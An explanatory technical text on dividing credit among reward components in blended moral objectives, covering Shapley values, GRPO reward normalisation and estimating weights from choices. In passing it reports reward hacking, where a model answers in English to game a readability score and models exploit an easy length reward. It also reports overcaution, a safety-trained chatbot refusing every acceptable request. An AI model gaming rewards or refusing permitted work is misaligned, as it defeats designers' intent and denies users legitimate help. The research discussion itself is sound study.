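#### A robot that stood still

MacGlashan and colleagues applied fractional influence to a simulated two-legged robot crossing rough ground. Its reward combined forward progress, penalties for falling and effort, and a term for keeping the head steady. In one run by a trained robot, forward progress dominated the decisions except at two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it had become stuck. In the second case, the falling penalty kept it standing. Averaging influence over the whole run would have hidden both exceptions.

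Early in training, the order was reversed. The falling penalty had most of the influence, while the predicted value of forward progress was close to zero. The robot did not move or predict that it would. A robot acting at random falls far more often than it walks, so it can easily learn to avoid falling by standing still before it discovers that walking is rewarded.

To fix this, MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on falling at 0.01 and raised it gradually to nearly 1 over a million training steps. In ten trials of each method, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 steps than robots trained with a constant weight. The constant weight did eventually produce good walkers, so raising the weight gradually mainly saved time.

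On Lunar Lander, the same measure gave results similar to those Juozapaitis and colleagues had found. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell.

#### Limits of component values

MacGlashan and colleagues name several limits of their method. It needs a reward with separate parts, and they studied only weighted sums. It works best with agents that learn Q-values, which the influence measure requires. The component values describe only the agent's current policy, so a designer who reweights them can't tell from the result what the agent would do after retraining with the new weights.

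Component values are predictions and can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, because the simulator waits before awarding it and the agent's inputs did not show how long the craft had been still. When MacGlashan and colleagues trained a predictor with that information, the correlation between predicted and actual landing rewards rose from 0.52 to almost 1.

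In a blended moral objective, a rule component that only subtracts points can never have a positive future total, so a positive prediction for it is an easy error to spot. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive predictions for components that could only give penalties, and traced them to the way their optimiser adjusted the network early in training.

Using separate component values also slows training. On the walking task, training ran at 174 steps a second without them and 142 with them. A version that also balanced the components' learning ran at only 26 steps a second, though it slightly outperformed the ordinary agent on average across eight tasks.

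### Changing the weight on lying

*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) applies component values to something much closer to a moral objective. It trains an agent to play Coup, a card game in which players may lie about which cards they hold. The agent separately predicted the total points it would earn from winning, lying successfully, catching other players' lies and tricking them into false accusations. A win was worth 10 points, and each of the other three was worth 1.

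During training, the agent chose its actions only to win, but it also learned to predict the other totals, so Keane and colleagues could add them to its decisions without retraining. They varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. At a weight of 1, up to 70 per cent of its actions were lies, and its win rate fell steadily as the weight rose. At negative weights, lying dropped almost to zero and the agent won nearly as often as before.

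Keane and colleagues suggest that lying helps in only a few situations in Coup. An agent that avoids lies has to change only those moves, but one that seeks them out has to take ever greater risks. The predictions may also have contributed, because they were based on the agent playing as it did in training, which became less true as the weight rose. The results at negative weights suggest that outdated predictions can still be good enough to guide an agent's choices, at least in a short game where it is always clear what counts as a lie.

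Other recent work applies reward decomposition outside moral settings. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cooperating agents that adjust video traffic on a wireless network. Of the three parts of the agents' reward, the share of data packets delivered contributed most to good performance. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) likewise divides the value of a footballer's action into expected totals of tactical features and a weight for each. These totals apply only to the style of play in the paper's data.

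*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates some of the manual work. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each part separately. The system then simulates what follows an action and divides the action's value by component and by time, which would show whether a rule penalty lies one step ahead or fifty. Other language models check and debug the rewritten code, but a designer would still want to confirm that the new parts add up to the original reward.

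In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) find that few methods exist for explaining agents with several objectives. They credit kinds of behaviour instead of components. They cut an agent's recorded movements into short segments, group similar ones and train new policies with one group left out. In a simulated running robot that has to balance speed against energy use, long leaps might turn out to increase speed but use more energy. Rajapakse and colleagues warn that if performance on every objective falls when a group is left out, the new policy may simply have had poor training data. They consider it better evidence when performance improves on one objective and declines on another.

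### Shapley values for the four cases

In an overdetermined decision such as case 3, either component alone would have led the customer assistant to the same reply. Differences in value and changes in the preferred action don't settle how to divide the credit for such a decision, but the Shapley value offers a principled division. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among the players, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) lists later uses in economics, political science and machine learning.

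The idea is to add the components one at a time, record how much each one changes the result when it joins, and average over every possible order. Let v(K) be the result with only the set of components K. For component i out of m components, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|K|! (m − |K| − 1)! / m!] × [v(K with i) − v(K)]

where the sum runs over every set K that leaves out i, and |K| is the number of components in K. With two components there are only two orders, so the value for the rules is

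φ_R = ½[v(rules) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(learned)]

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) applies Shapley values to the inputs of a policy and proves that they are the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the whole result. Two inputs with identical effects must get equal credit, and an input that never changes the result must get none. If the result is a weighted sum of several results, each input's credit must be the same weighted sum of its credits for those results.

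For the assistant, let v be 1 if a set of components reproduces the actual choice, 0 if it picks the other reply, and ½ if it leaves a tie. With neither component, every case is a tie, so v is ½. In case 2, adding the rules first raises v from ½ to 1, and adding them after the learned component raises it from 0 to 1. The rules' credit is the average of these gains, ½ and 1, which is ¾. Adding the learned component first lowers v from ½ to 0, and adding it second leaves v unchanged, so its credit is the average of −½ and 0, which is −¼.

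| Case | v(neither) | v(rules) | v(learned) | v(both) | Credit to rules | Credit to learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 2 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ¾ | −¼ |
| 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| 4 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −¼ | ¾ |
| Total | 2 | 2½ | 3 | 4 | ¾ | 1¼ |

A negative credit means the component counted against the actual choice. The credits in each case add up to ½, the improvement over a tie. Over all four cases they add up to 2, of which the rules account for 0.75, or 37.5 per cent.

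#### Why 37.5, 70 and 74 per cent can all be right

The rules have a nominal weight of 70 per cent but account for 74 per cent of the weighted gaps in these cases. The figures differ because the nominal weight sets the exchange rate between the components, while the share of the gaps measures their contribution. The Shapley share measures how much each component helps to reproduce the final choices, so it counts case 4, which the learned component wins by 0.05, as heavily as case 2, which the rules win by 0.58.

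The difference comes from which result is divided, and Shapley's method can divide other results too. If v is the lead of the chosen reply over the other one, each component's Shapley value is its own weighted gap, negative if the component opposed the choice. The rules' values are then 0, 0.70, 0.70 and −0.07, and the learned component's are 0.06, −0.12, 0.21 and 0.12, so the rules receive 83 per cent of the total. The figure of 74 per cent ignores the signs. A report of a component's "Shapley share" is therefore incomplete unless it states what was divided.

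When the result is the choice itself, the calculation for two components only requires counting cases. When the components conflict, the winner gets ¾ and the loser gets −¼. When they agree, each gets ¼, and when only one has a preference, it gets ½. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the rules won 10 decisions in 100, the learned component won 4, and the two agreed on 86. The rules' share is therefore 56 per cent, which is much closer to an even split than the 70/30 weights are.

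Counting every decision equally can make a rare but important rule look trivial. In the earlier example where a serious lie is an option in 2 per cent of decisions, the rules' Shapley share is only 2 per cent, although the assistant would tell about half of those lies without the rules. An investigator could instead define v as the harm avoided.

#### The choice of baseline

Shapley shares depend on a baseline, meaning what we assume the system does when components are missing. The table above counts a tie as ½, as if the assistant tossed a coin. Other assumptions give different shares for the same four decisions.

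| When the scores tie, the assistant … | Total for rules | Total for learned | Rules' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks at random | 0.75 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| sends reply A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| sends reply B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 25% |
| passes the customer to a human | 1.50 | 2.50 | 37.5% |

If the assistant's code sends the first reply in a tie, 50 per cent is an accurate figure for that code. If the order of the replies is arbitrary, the investigator should average the totals over both orders, which brings the share back to 37.5 per cent. In general, the baseline should be something the system might do without the component, and the investigator should report it next to the share. With only two components, the investigator can easily publish all four values of v for each case, so that readers can try other baselines.

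The problem is worse for methods that credit a policy's inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* points out that a policy does not define what an agent would do if some of its inputs were unknown. The formula for an action-time blend still works when one term is missing, but a training-time blend needs a separately trained policy for every combination of components.

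### Voting power

The American lawyer John Banzhaf made a related argument in 1965, that a legislator's power is not the same as the number of votes they hold. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The winning groups are the first member with the second, the first with the third, and all three together. The first member is critical in all three groups, because each would lose without those 50 votes. The second and third members are critical in one group each. By this count, the member with 1 vote has as much power as the member with 49.

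The comparison with a blended objective is exact only if each component puts all its weight on one option, as in Condorcet's method. But Banzhaf's method still applies to a weighted sum. It averages a component's effect over every combination of the others, weighting each combination equally, whereas Shapley's method gives equal weight to each order in which the components can be added.

The Shapley and Banzhaf methods agree when there are two components but can differ when there are three. In the earlier version of case 2, with the rule component split into two identical checkers, the Shapley values are ⅓ for each checker and −⅙ for the learned component. The corresponding Banzhaf values are ⅜ and −⅛.

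Under Banzhaf's method, the two checkers together get ¾, the same credit as the undivided rule component. Under Shapley's they get only ⅔, so a designer could change the rules' credit just by reorganising the code. However, the Shapley values add up to the ½ to be divided, whereas Banzhaf's add up to ⅝.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from elections in which no single vote was necessary. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote makes no difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that no voter helped to cause the victory. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as

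1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that voter. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the remaining votes became critical, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 5–4 win, each of the five has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

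In case 3, the investigator has to remove one component before the choice depends on the other, so each has a degree of responsibility of ½. In the other three cases, if a tie counts as a change, the component that settled the choice has a degree of 1 and the other has 0. Unlike a Shapley value, the degree of responsibility is never negative, so the rules' degree of 0 in case 4 doesn't show that they counted against the choice. The degrees also don't add up to a fixed total. The eleven voters' degrees sum to 11/6, so they can't be read as shares of a whole.

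Chockler and Halpern stress that their definition leaves out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter to moral responsibility. In case 2, a degree of responsibility of 1 for the rule component means that the choice depended on that component, but it does not establish who is morally responsible for the reply.

The order in which a system consults its components can also affect how much credit each one gets. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of ½ and Billy's has 0, because his rock never hit the bottle.

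A weighted sum has no such order because it combines both scores before choosing. But suppose another assistant blocks every reply that breaks a rule and computes learned scores only if several replies remain. In case 3, it blocks the cruel lie and sends the honest reply without computing a learned score. Both assistants send the customer the same reply, so an investigator who saw only the replies could not tell them apart. But the learned component's degree of responsibility is ½ in the first assistant and 0 in the second.

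## What changes when the blend trains the system instead of choosing its actions?

A chatbot trained on a blended moral objective does not compute the rule score or the learned score when it answers, so an investigator has no component to switch off. Deleting the rule checker and the learned model after training would not change the chatbot's answers.

The weights can therefore affect the chatbot only through the updates made during training. An investigator can use the training records to calculate how much each score contributed to those updates. Finding out what the chatbot learned from them is harder, because a score can supply most of the training signal and still have little effect on what the chatbot learns.

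### How GRPO combines several rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it takes four steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers, often between 4 and 16.
2. Each reward function scores every answer, and the algorithm adds up the weighted scores to get one total per answer.
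3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

The resulting number is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Larger advantages have more effect.

Suppose a chatbot in training gives four replies to a customer, with weights of 0.7 on the rules and 0.3 on the learned score.

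| Reply | Rule score | Learned score | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Gentler truth | 0 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Kindest truth | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Comforting lie | −1 | 0.9 | −0.43 | −1.72 |

The rule dominates this update. But if the chatbot had sampled a second blunt truth instead of the lie, every rule score would be 0, and the learned score alone would determine the advantages, whatever its weight. The kindest reply's advantage would rise to 1.63 because the algorithm would divide by a much smaller standard deviation.

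The rules would also contribute nothing if all four replies were serious lies, since each would lose the same amount. A rule can affect the policy's training only when replies in the same group differ in how badly they break it. As the chatbot learns not to lie, such groups become rarer, and the rules' share of the training signal shrinks even though nobody has changed the blend's weights.

### The reward that varies most

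Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the advantage follows each reward. For equally weighted rewards and a very large group,

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + X) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, X is zero and the correlation is simply σᵢ/σ. Two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total with a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. This is the same effect of spread that gives a widely varying score most of the variance in an action-time blend, but here it determines what the system learns.

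Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured how well the translation kept the meaning. The other, jReadability, measured how easy the text was to read, and its scores varied more from answer to answer. jReadability was also flawed because it gave very high scores to text without Japanese characters.

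A tenth of the way through training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still translated a sample sentence about technology into Japanese, and its output scored 0.33 for readability. A third of the way through, it answered in simple English and scored 0.99. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons.

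#### Normalising each reward separately

The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them up:

advantage = Σ (Rᵢ − group mean of Rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of Rᵢ)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each now has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K for K rewards, or 0.71 for two. With this method, the Llama model reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for BLEURT, and the judge preferred its output in 68.8 per cent of comparisons.

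Normalising the rewards separately reduced the influence of the flawed readability score but did not fix the score itself. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7 per cent of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then corrected the reward by adding a heavy penalty for outputs in the wrong language, after which the choice of algorithm mattered much less. The shares fell to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates were 71.5 and 74.0 per cent respectively.

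A designer who normalises each reward also has to apply the weights after normalising. Multiplying the rule score by 0.7 beforehand has no effect, because its standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the 0.7 cancels out in the division. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) applied the priority weights for their medical criteria before normalising, and they note that their method responds to the normalised scores rather than to the declared priorities.

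Like rescaling each score within a decision, normalising within a group can remove the difference between a severe violation and a minor one. In a group of four replies, rule scores of 0, 0, 0 and −1 standardise to the same values as 0, 0, 0 and −0.1.

When two objectives have equal influence, training may not improve either one much. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, leaving them at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but a designer who wanted some improvement in quality might disagree.

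### Different rewards, same signal

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) arrives at nearly the same method from a different objection to GRPO. It also standardises each reward within the group, then multiplies each by its weight, adds the results and normalises the sums across the whole training batch.

They object that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. Suppose each group has two answers, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In the first group, one answer earns both points and the other earns none. In the second, one answer earns a single point and the other earns none. GRPO's division makes the advantages in the two groups identical, while GDPO makes them twice as large in the first group.

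A weighted sum is supposed to ignore some of the lost distinctions. If two answers have equal totals because one is correct and the other is well formatted, they are equally good by the designer's formula. GDPO does not always separate such answers either. In the paper's example, two of three answers earn the first reward and the third earns the second. The paper says that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the standardised rewards cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero.

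Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Over five runs, an average of 76.3 per cent of the model's outputs had the correct format after ordinary GRPO, 80.7 per cent after GDPO, and 0 per cent after GRPO without the division.

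The division doesn't change the relative influence of two rewards within a group, so the failure must come from the relative size of updates across groups. Without the division, a group whose answers differ only in format produces a much smaller update than a group whose answers differ in correctness. That probably left the format reward too weak to learn from. An investigator who compared only the ranges of the two rewards would have predicted the same result with and without the division.

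### An easy reward at four weights

Liu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, giving it one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, as percentages.

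| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

Halving the length weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. A clear effect appeared only at a weight of 0.25, where the model still eliminated about 95 per cent of its original violations. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights.

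The relative weight of the rewards explains much of this. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p if it writes a long answer and q if it keeps to the length limit. A long answer earns an average reward of p, and a short one earns q plus the length weight, so the short answer earns more whenever the weight exceeds p − q. At a weight of 0.5, a long answer earns more only if it raises the model's chance of being right by more than 50 percentage points.

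By that standard, all four weights were high. With GRPO at a weight of 1, the model lost 5 points of accuracy on AIME but kept 84 more answers in every 100 within the length limit, a trade that increases the total reward at any length weight above about 0.06. The threshold is probably somewhat higher, since training on correctness alone might have raised accuracy. Training favored the easy reward at every weight in the sweep, but a much smaller weight might have given a different result.

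How easy a reward is to earn also affects when a model learns to earn it. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model with equal reward weights, it earned nearly all of the reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. The walking robot that learned to avoid falling by standing still went through a similar stage. Correctness later recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it started to decline again after about 400 steps.

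### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues changed the reward instead of lowering the weight further. With their conditional reward, a short answer earned the length point only if it was also correct. The table shows the results of repeating the sweep with this reward.

| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
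| 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

With GDPO at a weight of 1, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 4.9 per cent.

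With this condition, the model no longer gets points for giving up quickly on a hard problem. A short answer now earns q(1 + w) on average, where w is the length weight, and a long answer still earns p. If the model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time with a long answer and 20 per cent with a short one, the original reward favours the short answer at any weight above 0.4, while the conditional reward favours it only above 2.

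Liu and colleagues report that the weight's effect also becomes more predictable. This holds for GRPO, where each cut in the weight led to more violations. But for GDPO on AIME, nearly all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and the three lower weights gave almost indistinguishable results. They report no repeat runs for either sweep, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

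### What carries over to moral rewards

The algebra of normalisation is the same for moral scores as for scores of correctness, length, format and readability. The sweep results transfer less well because they depend on how hard each objective was for a particular model.

A system trained on a blended moral objective may well learn to follow rules sooner than it learns kindness and good judgement, because a chatbot can satisfy many rules by refusing to answer. OpenAI's researchers found this when their first chatbot trained on human safety ratings refused every acceptable request.

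A designer could also make one moral reward conditional on the other, for example by rewarding considerateness only when a reply breaks no serious rule. A comforting lie would then earn nothing for being comforting. But a polite refusal would still earn both rewards, so this condition would not discourage needless refusals. Liu and colleagues make the easy reward depend on the hard one, so a designer using their approach first has to find out which reward is easier. The resulting objective is also no longer a simple weighted sum, and the nominal weight alone doesn't give the exchange rate between the rewards.

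### Should a reward that varies widely count for more?

MO-GRPO and GDPO reduce the influence of rewards with a wide spread. Several later proposals restore or increase that influence, on the grounds that the system has little left to learn from a reward with little spread.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, had already observed that some objectives stop improving early but keep the same weight for the rest of training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, argue that separate normalisation makes this worse. In their example, a model has almost mastered one reward, so its four answers differ on it by only about 0.05, mostly because of noise. Standardising inflates those differences to 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a reward the model is still learning, and the noise changes which answer ranks higher. A calculation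 in *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports the concern by showing that dividing by a smaller spread raises the minimum error in GRPO's updates.

SAW therefore weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. But noise can also cause a wide spread. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice among 50 options with three rewards whose average values were highest for the same options. One reward had random noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the other two had noise with standard deviations of about 1 and 0.1. The reward with the widest spread was the least informative, and GRPO improved the other two slowly or not at all. Normalising each reward separately improved all three.

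The proposals disagree partly because spread reflects noise and the choice of units as well as real differences between answers. Dividing by the mean removes the effect of units but not the noise. If a language model grades the answers, an investigator can estimate the noise by having it score the same answers twice.

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also gives more weight to rewards with a high standard deviation. It multiplies each standardised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the earlier division. Within a group, the rewards therefore have exactly the same relative influence as in GRPO, and only the size of the whole update changes. The same is true of *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). In its example, one reward accounts for 91 per cent of the variance of the total. The method stops that reward from controlling the size of the update, but the reward still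 dominates the ranking of the answers.

The experiments don't settle the matter. In mathematics tests by Jiang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 25.8 per cent accuracy before training, 42.2 per cent after training with DVAO and 13.4 per cent after training with GDPO. Liu and colleagues found no such collapse with GDPO. Jiang and colleagues also tested separate normalisation without GDPO's final normalisation across the batch, and accuracy was 38.8 per cent, so separate normalisation alone can't explain the collapse.

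#### Rewards near their maximum

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a reward's average instead of its spread. They standardise each reward and multiply its weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is how far the average has risen from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1), and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. In their tests on mathematics, this improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons while format and length stayed near the levels they had already reached.

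The same method could be dangerous when applied to a moral rule. Suppose a chatbot tells a serious lie in 2 per cent of its replies but breaks no other rule, and its learned scores average 0.6. With γ = 1, the weight on the rules falls from 0.7 to 0.014 and the weight on the learned score from 0.3 to 0.12. In a group of 16 replies with one lie, the lie's standardised rule score is −3.9. If its learned score is one standard deviation above average, its combined score is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, so training would make the lie more likely. At the original weights, the combined score would have been −2.4.

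If lying became more common, the rules would regain some weight, so the chatbot might settle at a low rate of lying. An answer format that is right 98 per cent of the time may need no more attention, but a rule against serious lies is meant to prevent the remaining 2 per cent. SAW would also reduce the weight on such a rule as violations became rare.

#### Weak points and overlaps

Montero and colleagues, at Apple, object to averaging standardised rewards because a high score on one can hide a failure on another. They replace the average with a "soft minimum", which gives the most weight to the reward on which an answer scores lowest. In the group of four replies above, the comforting lie has standardised scores of −1.73 on the rules and 1.26 on the learned component. The average is −0.23, while the soft minimum, with a typical setting, is −1.39. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that the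 method can also amplify errors, because a low score may reflect a faulty grader.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) addresses correlation between rewards, which none of the normalisation methods removes. When two rewards rise and fall together, their common part enters the sum twice. The paper's method transforms the standardised rewards into uncorrelated components and applies the designer's weights to those.

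Olaleye and colleagues point out that the right correction depends on what the designer means by a weight. If a weight is the value of one unit of raw reward, no correction for correlation is needed, and adding up the rewards before normalising is correct. If it applies only to the part of each reward that the others don't share, their method is closer to what the designer intended.

The correction can make a weight negative, as it can in country rankings. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the smaller weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds 0.72, and a chatbot would then be trained to be less considerate. Olaleye and colleagues observed this in a mathematics task with weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights were 2.94 and −2.01, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Conditional rewards make high correlations more likely, because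 one reward can be earned only when the other is.

### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

A weight that works for one model may fail for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying ability on faulty rewards, some of which had the right components with the wrong weights. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward but lower on the intended one. In some cases, behaviour changed sharply once agents passed a threshold of ability, and the intended reward fell abruptly.

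Flip points suggest one way this could happen. An agent's behaviour may look acceptable only because the agent cannot carry out the option that scores highest under a misweighted reward. Once it can, it switches to that option, even though the weights have not changed. The Llama model's move from Japanese to English was a comparable switch within a single training run. Results from a weight sweep on a small model are therefore weak evidence about a larger model, or about the same model after more training.

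### What to record during training

The components are no longer in use once training ends, so an investigator needs records of each component's reward made during training. Recording only the total reward is not enough, because one component can rise while another falls.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of each reward | An objective that has stopped improving or no longer separates answers |
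| Correlation of each reward with the advantage | A reward that dominates the training signal |
| Correlations between rewards | Components that duplicate or oppose each other |
| Share of groups in which each reward varies | A rule that rarely has a chance to teach |
| Effective weight of each reward after any correction | A reward that training is pushing down |
| Worst cases and sample answers | Failures that the averages hide |

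Most of these need only the scores the algorithm already computes. SAW calculates the means and standard deviations at every step to set its weights, and He and colleagues found that this added less than 3 per cent to training time.

For negative weights, Olaleye and colleagues propose an "inversion index", which divides the size of the most negative effective weight by the largest positive one. The index is zero if no weight is negative, and it reached 0.69 in the mathematics task where the format score collapsed.

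Average rewards can stay high while a problem develops. In the runs by Liu and colleagues with the smaller mathematics model, GRPO kept the average length reward almost perfect throughout, but the longest answer in each batch began to grow sharply after about 400 steps. Reading sample answers can also reveal problems that scores miss. For example, an output can have a readability score of 0.99 but be in English when it shouldn't be.

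### Why one run is not enough

When an investigator retrains a policy without a component, the new policy may differ from the original partly by chance, for example because the model sampled different answers during training. A random seed is the number that fixes those chance events, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different policies.

Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, using five seeds for each method, and tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers. At the end of training, 14-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO on a single overall score averaged 0.143, with a standard deviation of 0.117 between seeds. Models trained with GDPO averaged 0.042, with a standard deviation of 0.084.

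The best scores reached during training varied less. They averaged 0.254 for RVPO and 0.207 for GDPO, with standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.032. If scores follow a bell curve, an investigator who trained one model with each method would still rank the methods in the wrong order about 1 time in 10. Averaging over five seeds lowers that risk to about 1 in 500.

Testing one trained model repeatedly is no substitute for training several with different seeds. He and colleagues average four evaluations for each result, which reduces random variation from testing but not from training. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.2 points for their smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one. Training with another seed might reverse these differences. The main comparisons by Wang and colleagues also use only one training run per configuration.

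GRPO also complicates an ablation because it rescales the remaining reward. In the group of four replies, the learned score contributes 0.22 to the comforting lie's advantage when the rules are present and 1.26 when they are removed, nearly six times as much. The retrained policy therefore not only lacks the rules but also receives a much stronger signal from the learned component. To separate these effects, an investigator can train more policies without the rules but with the original divisor, again using several seeds.

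## Can the priorities be recovered from choices or from the system's own account?

Weight sweeps, ablations and training records require access to the component scores or to the training run. A regulator who wants to know how a company's chatbot weighs honesty against kindness usually has neither. The regulator can still give the chatbot choices and infer its priorities from what it picks, or ask it what its priorities are.

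### Estimating weights from paired choices

Suppose an outside investigator can't see the customer assistant's formula but can show the assistant two replies at a time and record which one it picks. The assistant now chooses with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, so it picks the reply with the higher total more often but not always.

In every pair, one reply is accurate and the other is more considerate but contains a falsehood. The falsehood has a severity of 0.1 or 0.2, and the considerate reply beats the accurate one by 0.2 or 0.4 on the learned score. The investigator shows the assistant 100 pairs for each combination.

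| Severity of falsehood | Advantage in considerateness | Times assistant chose the false reply | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 73 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 | −0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 45 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 17 | −1.59 |

To get the log-odds, divide the number of false replies chosen by the number of accurate ones and take the natural logarithm. Logistic regression then fits the formula

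log-odds = b_L × (advantage in considerateness) − b_R × (severity of falsehood)

by finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. In this example, simple subtraction gives almost the same answer. Raising the severity by 0.1 lowers the log-odds by about 1.4 at either level of considerateness, so b_R is about 14. Raising the advantage by 0.2 adds about 1.2, so b_L is about 6. The ratio, 14/6 or 2.3, is the trade-off rate w/(1 − w) for a weight of 0.7. With 400 choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.1 to 2.6, which puts w between 0.67 and 0.72.

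The investigator can learn about the weights only from the ratio of the coefficients, because their size depends on how consistently the assistant chooses. An assistant with the same weights and half the randomness would have coefficients of 28 and 12.

If the assistant always took the reply with the highest total, the regression would have no best answer, because larger coefficients would always fit slightly better. But the choices would still put limits on the ratio. The assistant would accept a falsehood of 0.1 for an advantage of 0.4, so the ratio must be below 4. It would refuse a falsehood of 0.2 for the same advantage, so the ratio must be above 2. The investigator could narrow this range by adding pairs that are closer to a tie.

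### What can distort the estimate

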